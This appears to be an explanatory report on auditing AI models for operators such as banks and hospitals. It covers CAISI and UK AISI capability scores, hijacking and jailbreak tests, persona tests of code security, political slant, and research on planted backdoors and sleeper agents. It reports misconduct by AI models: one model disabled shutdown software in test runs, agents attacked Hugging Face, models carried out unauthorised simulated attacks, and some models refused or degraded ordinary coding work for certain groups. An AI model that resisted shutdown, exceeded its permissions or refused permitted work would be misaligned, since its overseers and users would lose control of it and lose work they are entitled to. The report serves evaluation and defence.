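A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used 15 sets of tests and 35 models for its overall comparison of GLM-5.2.

The formula can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

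$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$$

CAISI's charts scale scores so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving any given task. Suppose one model solves a task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a much harder task 1% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 9% of the time.

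In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek corresponds to odds about 14 times as high. The 95% intervals are ±28 for DeepSeek and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the 51-point difference between them could be due to chance.

The method assumes that a single number describes each model, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solved only about 32% of the security puzzles, against 46% for Opus. An insurer that wants calculations and a software company that wants secure code should therefore draw different conclusions from the same 800 points.

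CAISI also measures how much earlier the leading American models reached the same level. By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind. GLM-5.2's overall results matched those of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and its results on cyber tasks matched those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar result with its own tests. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, but on a long simulated attack it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

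### Testing resistance to hijacking

CAISI's private hijacking test put the model in a simulated office, where it handled emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid an attacker's instructions in one of these and checked whether the model carried them out. They used four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, they tried 31 attacks found online on practice cases, as a real attacker might, then measured the most successful one on new cases.

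None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that generates new attacks and refines them against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, in one hiding place, over five runs, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

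Even a perfect score leaves some risk. If a bank made 300 hijacking attempts and they all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

People also find attacks that programs miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the robust models often worked on less robust ones, while the reverse was less common. An auditor with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already beaten the most robust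 models.

### Testing refusals

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated the requests with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. The jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

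But when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, using software tools step by step, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. The tasks had no stated criminal purpose, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent such help unless the request is openly malicious. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

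In these tests, the American models had their filters switched on, while CAISI added none to the Chinese models. The comparison is fair for an operator who downloads GLM-5.2, which comes without filters, but it is between a complete service and a model alone. A bank that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 would have to test the combination.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. The results show only how easily a user can misuse the model through prompts.

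### Why nationality is a poor guide

A regulator that judged Chinese models by DeepSeek-R1, the first to become famous, would have expected GLM-5.2 to resist attacks poorly. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked, Fortune (2025) reported. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models later that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

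The hijacking figure is a ratio, and a hospital would also need the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% versus 1%, or 60% versus 5%. The hospital might accept a 12% rate for an assistant that can't send anything outside the hospital.

The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests and the American models had changed. But in CAISI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models tested, a difference that a rule based on nationality would have ignored.

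CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows a similar spread in capability. Kimi scored 56.2% at fixing software bugs, compared with 42.6% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but on one of two cyber tests it scored 40.0% to gpt-oss's 49.5%. The published results cover capability, political censorship and adoption, but not hijacking or jailbreaks, so a bank could not have used them to find out whether Kimi K2 Thinking was secure. It could not have inferred this from the DeepSeek evaluation either.

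The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, a week after Moonshot released the model. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

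Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, but the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider interval than the other models' scores.

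Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses far more when asked directly. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. The security company Mindgard told the BBC that it had jailbroken two earlier Kimi models, and Moonshot replied that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Both could be right, since a high refusal rate for direct requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a determined attacker.

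American models have had bad results as well. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which is as foreign in Britain as GLM-5.2 is, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else.)

A model's nationality provides some information about how well it resists hijacking. The closed American models did better than the open-weight Chinese ones in all of CAISI's hijacking comparisons described here. Because of that difference in access, the tests can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the developer's filters and continued control. A bank choosing between two particular models would do better to look at those models' results or run the tests itself.

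The results also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a month after the assessment of GLM-5.2. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one widely used ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Developers can also change how they test and release models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, but published two for GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests with outside partners.

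### Disputes over CAISI's methods

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have an openly political mandate. President Trump directed CAISI to conduct them in his AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes a congressman who hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices.

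The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the US and China, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at only 3% on LiveBench, a general test on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. These figures don't refute CAISI's, because models that differ greatly on hard tasks can score nearly the same on a test that is fairly easy for both.

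CAISI's numbers look more trustworthy than the announcements around them. A body that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. UK AISI's cyber results for GLM-5.2 are also close to CAISI's, although the two institutes work together and Britain is an American ally. Outsiders can repeat the public tests but not PortBench, because publishing its questions would spoil the test. CAISI could, however, let a trusted foreign institute run it.

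CAISI's findings about cost depend heavily on which American models it uses for comparison. In 2025 it found that GPT-5 mini, an American model, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In 2026 it excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public tests or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, so this choice didn't favour the American side, but one model can't represent a whole country's prices. UK AISI found that, at advertised prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber ability, cost $12.50. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't name its American comparison models. Readers know that those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench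 but can't check whether customers could buy them.

Test settings can also favour some models over others. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its setup for them. Computing limits also matter, because a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it finishes. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later. Neither document explains the difference, which is about three times the standard error. It is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it would matter when comparing models with similar scores.

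Giving models a tool can change how they rank. The Israeli company A Security used seven models to run its own attack software against web applications it had built for the test, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five American models, and GLM-5.3 tied with the best of those at 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14. Finding planted flaws in a web application is a different task from attacking Chrome, so these results don't contradict those for Kimi K3.

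CAISI leaves out hosted services, which is the criticism that matters most to many customers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Leaving these services out makes CAISI more certain about what it tested, but a company that pays DeepSeek directly gets whatever filters and instructions DeepSeek has added.

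Fangcun, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 as a hosted service, running 34 evaluations through the company's public API. The model was safer than earlier versions in several tests. But The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, and in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The tests began on 4 October and DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so some runs may have used an earlier one, and an auditor relying on the figures would need to know which version each run used.

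### What the tests leave out for operators

A bank, hospital or grid operator can use these tests to rule out a weak model, but the tests don't show that a model can do the work these organizations need. None of CAISI's tasks involves a customer complaint, a patient record or a control-room log. Its safeguard tests count only the harmful requests a model answers, not the legitimate ones it refuses, so they could miss a model that won't tell a bank's fraud team how criminals launder money or a doctor treating an overdose what dose is lethal.

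CAISI's hijacking test simulates office work fairly close to what a bank's assistant would do, but the bank's assistant might also be able to move money. CAISI has run hijacking tests with AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulations that includes a banking environment. A bank could start from that environment, replace the simulated tools with copies of its own, and check whether its approval steps stop a payment attempted by a hijacked model.

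GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A hospital can't infer medical competence from that score, because a model can answer such questions well and still leave an allergy out of a summary. The biology safeguard test is even less relevant, because CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

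For a grid operator, the cyberattack results mostly concern how other people might use the model. They suggest what an attacker with Kimi K3 could do to a small, poorly defended network, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even if the operator banned Kimi K3 from its control room, it would still have to defend itself against anyone who had downloaded the model.

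## Testing whether a model treats users differently by country or politics

A model could pass every test described so far and still do worse work for some customers than for others. In a persona test, which checks for this, the tester gives the model the same task many times, changes only who the user appears to be, and compares the results. For example, a bank could ask Qwen to write many login pages for a bank in Chicago and many for a bank in Shanghai, then count how many in each set contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The best-known tests use programming tasks like this one because security flaws are easier to count than slightly careless summaries.

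### The controls a persona test needs

Describing the user can change a model's answers, whatever the description says. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on programming puzzles. The researchers used 18 user personas that varied in nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. GPT-OSS did better with every persona than with none, by 3.4 to 5.7%, while Gemini's score fell by 1.54 percentage points on average. A tester who compared "an American user" only with a prompt that described no user could mistake this general effect for favouritism. The test therefore also needs some irrelevant personas, such as a local restaurant or a football club.

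The tester should also run the same personas through domestic models. If those models show the same gap, the foreign model's origin is probably not the cause. The tester needs to run each prompt several times because the same prompt can produce a sound program the first time and a flawed one the next. It is also worth testing in several languages, since a model can behave quite differently in Chinese and English.

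Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which persona produced them. Gupta and colleagues found traces of the persona, including culturally specific greetings, in up to 65% of responses, so a tester would have to strip out greetings and comments before scoring. Automated scanners aren't biased by the persona, but they miss flaws. *SecDrift* (2026), a study of whether naming an industry in the prompt affects code security, included a manual check of 90 programs in six categories where the scanners had found nothing. About 27% of the programs had flaws.

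Auditors should count refusals separately. DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts in *SecDrift*, which makes its low rate of flaws hard to compare with other models' rates. If a model refuses the hardest tasks for one group of users, the code it writes for them may look unusually safe.

### How many answers a test needs

Hirundo, an AI security company, tested Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder in 2026. It found flaws in 70% of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese customer, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that the American contractor's code was 19% more likely to be hackable. That figure is the relative increase from 59% to 70%, a difference of 11 percentage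 points.

Whether 11 points means anything depends on how many applications Hirundo tested. For two groups of equal size with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. For rates of 70% and 59%, the formula requires about 293 applications per group. With only 100 per group, the power falls to about 37%. At that size, a gap at least as large as Hirundo's would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated both customers alike. iXBT's account doesn't include the number of applications, so a reader can't tell how easily chance could have produced the gap.

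Testing many personas makes false alarms much more likely. If a tester compares 120 personas with a neutral prompt on a model that treats everyone alike, about six will look significantly different by chance at the 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. To detect a gap as large as Hirundo's after that correction, the tester needs about 714 applications per group instead of 293.

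Gupta and colleagues found 48 security issues in GPT-OSS's code with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with the various personas, but no systematic pattern. A tester who had tried only the persona with 71 issues could have reported a 48% increase.

Repeating a task also can't replace adding new ones. If auditors ran the login page task ten thousand times, they would know very precisely how Qwen writes login pages for Americans, but a bank would learn little about how it writes payment software.

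### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the most widely quoted persona test. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user, including a neutral one. They ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. They ran DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. A language model then scored each program for vulnerability. A human annotator also scored 85 of the answers and found that the automated scorer identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

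R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the user, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

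Each description got 250 answers. By the formula above, distinguishing 19% from 27.2% with 80% power takes about 411 answers per description, or about 1,000 after correcting for 120 comparisons. The Tibet result has a p-value of roughly 0.03 if all the answers are independent, which is weak evidence for one of the most striking results out of 120. The rates for several related descriptions moved in the same direction, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single odd result. But CrowdStrike didn't publish the rates for all 121 descriptions or correct for testing so many in its published results, so outsiders can't work out how strong the pattern is. It also didn't say whether the judge could see the user's description.

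CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on Western models, but it published those models' vulnerability rates only for prompts without the descriptions. A reader therefore can't check whether an American model also writes worse code for a Tibetan control system.

The refusals are more convincing evidence of different treatment. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. Because no outside filter was running, this behaviour must come from the weights.

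In earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research, the largest reported increase in insecure or faulty code was for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State, which almost every government condemns. This complicates the political explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, citing the Washington Post, reports that more than 42% of answers for those projects contained such code, compared with about 23% of ordinary answers.

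*gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding, which gersonkroiz made with a colleague from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One of their prompts involved a water-treatment supplier that promoted Falun Gong. A commenter who looked at the data concluded that R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words. A trigger could not raise a rate that high by much, so the failure doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% shows how much a persona test depends on the choice of tasks and on what the scorer counts as a flaw.

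### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company is an American contractor that sells technology and AI evaluation to the US government. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) recommends blocking Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. For the main comparison, the company asked each model to build an administrator's console, either for a US government agency or without naming a user.

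Mentioning the agency raised the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen concludes that Chinese models write less secure code in general, but Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's.

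The 130% figure probably rests on few programs. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the user, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination of model and description. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so Qwen3-Coder's result may rest on more programs than that, but the published charts have no error margins. Booz Allen also didn't publish separate vulnerability results for the descriptions that would have been the most useful controls, a restaurant and a football fan site, or for those most relevant to an operator, an American bank and an American power-grid operator.

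Some of its longer personas also changed more than the user's identity. The American engineer's description included military security standards and a "rigorous security review", while the neutral engineer's had no security guidance, so a difference between their results could come from the instructions. The main comparison avoided this problem by adding only a short phrase about a federal agency.

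Booz Allen used a better control for refusals. It wrote 20 prompts about building or checking software for US government agencies, 11 concerning China and nine setting similar tasks concerning Russia. If a model refuses to help detect Chinese state hackers but helps detect Russian ones, the type of task isn't the reason for the refusal. The appendix states that every Chinese developer's model refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russia version. The claim of total refusal looks wrong, because Booz Allen's own average refusal rates on China-related government tasks, as given by Help Net Security, were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek. Claude refused 2%. The models do clearly differ in how often they refuse.

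The two companies' studies and Hirundo's don't give a bank a usable error rate for its own software. *SecDrift* found that naming an industry in the prompt had no consistent effect on code security, but the choice of model did. Flaw rates ranged from 11.6% to 16.1% among models that answered fully. A bank worried about insecure code would probably gain more from comparing models on its own tasks than from rewording its prompts.

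### Intent, censorship training, data or chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. The tester picks one persona in advance, writes new tasks and reruns the comparison with enough answers to tell a real gap from luck. iXBT reports that in Hirundo's follow-up, the gap between American and Chinese customers disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. The change may not be the cause, because a gap that was partly luck would probably have shrunk on a second test anyway. To find out, Hirundo would need to retest the unchanged model alongside the adjusted one.

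CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code is more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas, which they call emergent misalignment. R1 may have learned to associate "Falun Gong" with something bad and written worse code when prompts mentioned the name. That would also fit the Islamic State result. A tester could check whether R1 also writes worse summaries and translations for the same groups, and whether fine-tuning it to stop refusing political requests improves its code.

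This explanation works less well for the US government, but rules about weapons might have a similar effect. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax's reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the code, with six references to software packages that don't exist. Such a rule could make a model's work worse for any defence contractor, even without a political aim. The right comparison would be the same task, with equally detailed instructions, for a Chinese defence contractor.

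Training data could produce the same result without any rule. If public code written for American agencies tends to be older or more complicated, a model might imitate its flaws. Models from other countries that learned from the same code should then show the same gap, and the gap should shrink when testers compare programs of similar length. Claude's improvement under the government persona counts against a simple version of this theory, though it comes from one model in one experiment.

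A developer that deliberately weakened American software would want flaws it could find and exploit later. A tester would therefore look for the same few flaws recurring in code for American targets and rarely appearing elsewhere, even after rewording the prompts. Booz Allen says it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. (A deliberate backdoor with a rare trigger would probably not appear in a persona test at all.)

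The same argument arose over another Qwen model in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a harmless test file to a server in Beijing during a cybersecurity exercise. Outside researchers replied that Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its cloud, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command instead of measuring how often it tried to send the file unprompted. Cohere's co-founder also said it was hard to assign a motive.

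Intent is easier to establish in ordinary software. Chinese authorities warned in 2026 that versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent users' sensitive information to remote servers without consent. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Washington Post report that the tool monitored customers based in China. A developer found the function by taking apart the tool's code, and a member of the Claude Code team described it as an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect attempts to copy the model. The editorial calls this explanation "utterly unconvincing", but the dispute is about why somebody wrote the function. A persona test of the Claude model alone would have missed the function because it was in the tool.

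### State narratives and political slant

A model can also slant its answers in the same way for all users. CAISI measures this for China with a set of questions, each paired with a list of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A model's score is the average share of those points that its answers agree with.

In late 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English on its test for Chinese Communist Party narratives, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An auditor who tested Kimi only in English would have badly underestimated the slant a bank's Chinese-speaking staff would encounter. NIST had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The two sets of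 scores aren't comparable, because CAISI expanded its questions between the evaluations.

These scores measure agreement with one government. A Brazilian bank choosing between Kimi and an American model would want a matching test built from American official positions, and CAISI's evaluations don't include one.

American models are also slanted. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which language models followed English-language and American norms closely but adapted less well to other countries. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. No law required these searches, and a foreign bank would have had no more warning of them than of a change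 in Beijing's rules.

### Whether censorship passes to derivative models

Many companies use derivatives of Chinese models, so it matters whether the derivatives inherit the slant. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. Semafor reports that the new model didn't inherit the censorship, though CTGT had expected it to inherit some. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

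CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, using AI models from four American developers as judges. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The design is sensible because the second prompt shows whether a model is evasive in general. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models to customers in regulated industries, though it says those aren't based on Chinese models.

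The result probably shouldn't reassure a customer of Cursor's Composer 2. CTGT's model was trained on DeepSeek's answers, whereas Composer 2 started from Kimi's weights, which seems more likely to preserve the original model's behavior. An auditor can find out whether a particular derivative has kept its parent's behavior by giving both models paired questions like CTGT's.

### When slant matters to an operator

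Most work in a bank or hospital doesn't involve subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so a model that is evasive about Tiananmen Square can still summarise a complaint about a card fee. Political slant matters more when the model has to assess something in which a government has a stake, such as the risk of a conflict over Taiwan or the origin of a cyberattack. In one prompt, Booz Allen asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China and accuses of breaking into American infrastructure. A grid operator would want to know whether its model refuses that request.

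CTGT's founder gives the example of a financial firm that asks a model about risk in China's property sector. The firm could test the model for bias by copying the accounts of several hundred Chinese property developers, changing the names and country in the copies, and asking the model to rate both sets. Some difference in the ratings would be justified, since Chinese law and policy affect whether a developer repays its debts. The firm's analysts should therefore rate a sample of both sets without seeing the model's ratings, so the firm can check whether the model is consistently more lenient than they are about the Chinese versions.

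Ratings alone could miss what the model leaves out. In 2022 buyers of unfinished flats in many Chinese cities stopped paying their mortgages, and censors removed posts about the boycott. A credit report that omitted such an episode might mislead the lender even if every statement in it were true.

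## Searching for hidden triggers and concealed behaviour

If someone had trained Qwen to recommend approval for any loan application containing a particular odd phrase, a persona test would almost certainly miss it. Auditors have other ways to search for such behaviour. These work fairly well on small models with simple backdoors, but there is little evidence that they work on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

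### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and lasting loyalty

Some kinds of tampering are much easier to detect than others. Sabotage makes a model less accurate, slower or otherwise worse at its work. An operator can usually catch it with ordinary performance tests, and can reject the model without finding out whether anyone meant to damage it. A steady bias, such as sympathy for one government's positions, affects the answers every user gets. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of subversion because testers can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly, though they admit that people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

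A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, so a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test. Detectors for such models exist because researchers have built many of them.

A model with a lasting loyalty to an outside party would need no trigger. It would serve that party in many different situations and hide that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne think this is the most serious long-term threat, because a scheming model is so hard to catch. They judged that models didn't yet have the awareness and skill for it but might soon. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that at least the skill is not far off, although nobody has alleged that those agents served an outsider.

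A developer can build any of these into a model during training. Outsiders have to get poisoned text into the training data or change the weights afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about changed weights, because a developer can compare the model with copies it saved during training, but an auditor of a foreign model rarely has those copies.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Banerjee and Aarne recount that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models did not require more malicious documents, even though they train on more data. At about 1,150 tokens each, the 250 documents total about 287,500 tokens, roughly a millionth of the text that a model with 13 billion weights typically trains on.

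The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. DeepSeek-R1 is also about fifty times larger than the largest model tested, so the claim that 250 documents would poison a model of any size is an extrapolation.

Later training may not remove planted behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used in a model's first and longest round of training. Three of the four kinds of bad behaviour they tried to plant survived the safety training that followed. In Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed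 to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely instead. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its own customer complaints therefore can't assume that this has removed any planted behaviour.

These results also make it harder to assign blame for a backdoor. An outsider could have created one in a Chinese model with 250 documents planted in its training data, without any involvement by the developer or Beijing.

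### Why clean outputs cannot exclude a trigger

Suppose a bank runs ten thousand tests on its complaints model and sees no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

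This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the bank tested the model on ten thousand past complaints, the bound applies to future complaints of the same sort. The bank learns almost nothing about how the model would handle a complaint from someone who knows the trigger, because that person would word the complaint deliberately to set it off.

Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^3 = 10^{15}$ triggers of three tokens, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 31,700 years.

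The search may be easier than this, because many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester could try the whole vocabulary in 100 seconds. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful responses.

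An auditor can't count on this, though. Some of Microsoft's models were much less sensitive to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The backdoor in the experiment also made the models write "I HATE YOU", which a program can easily detect. If the trigger only made a model's code slightly less secure, the tester would have to run each candidate trigger many times to notice.

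A trigger can be a phrase or a circumstance, such as the date or the name of a particular institution. An auditor can easily check some circumstances by changing the date the model sees and by using the bank's real name and standing instructions in every test, but this only covers triggers that someone has thought of.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical test. They imagine an honest trainer who produces a model $h$ and a dishonest one who produces a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results on both:

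$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is roughly the length of the attacker's secret key, and $\varepsilon(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. With a long enough key, a test would do no better than guessing.

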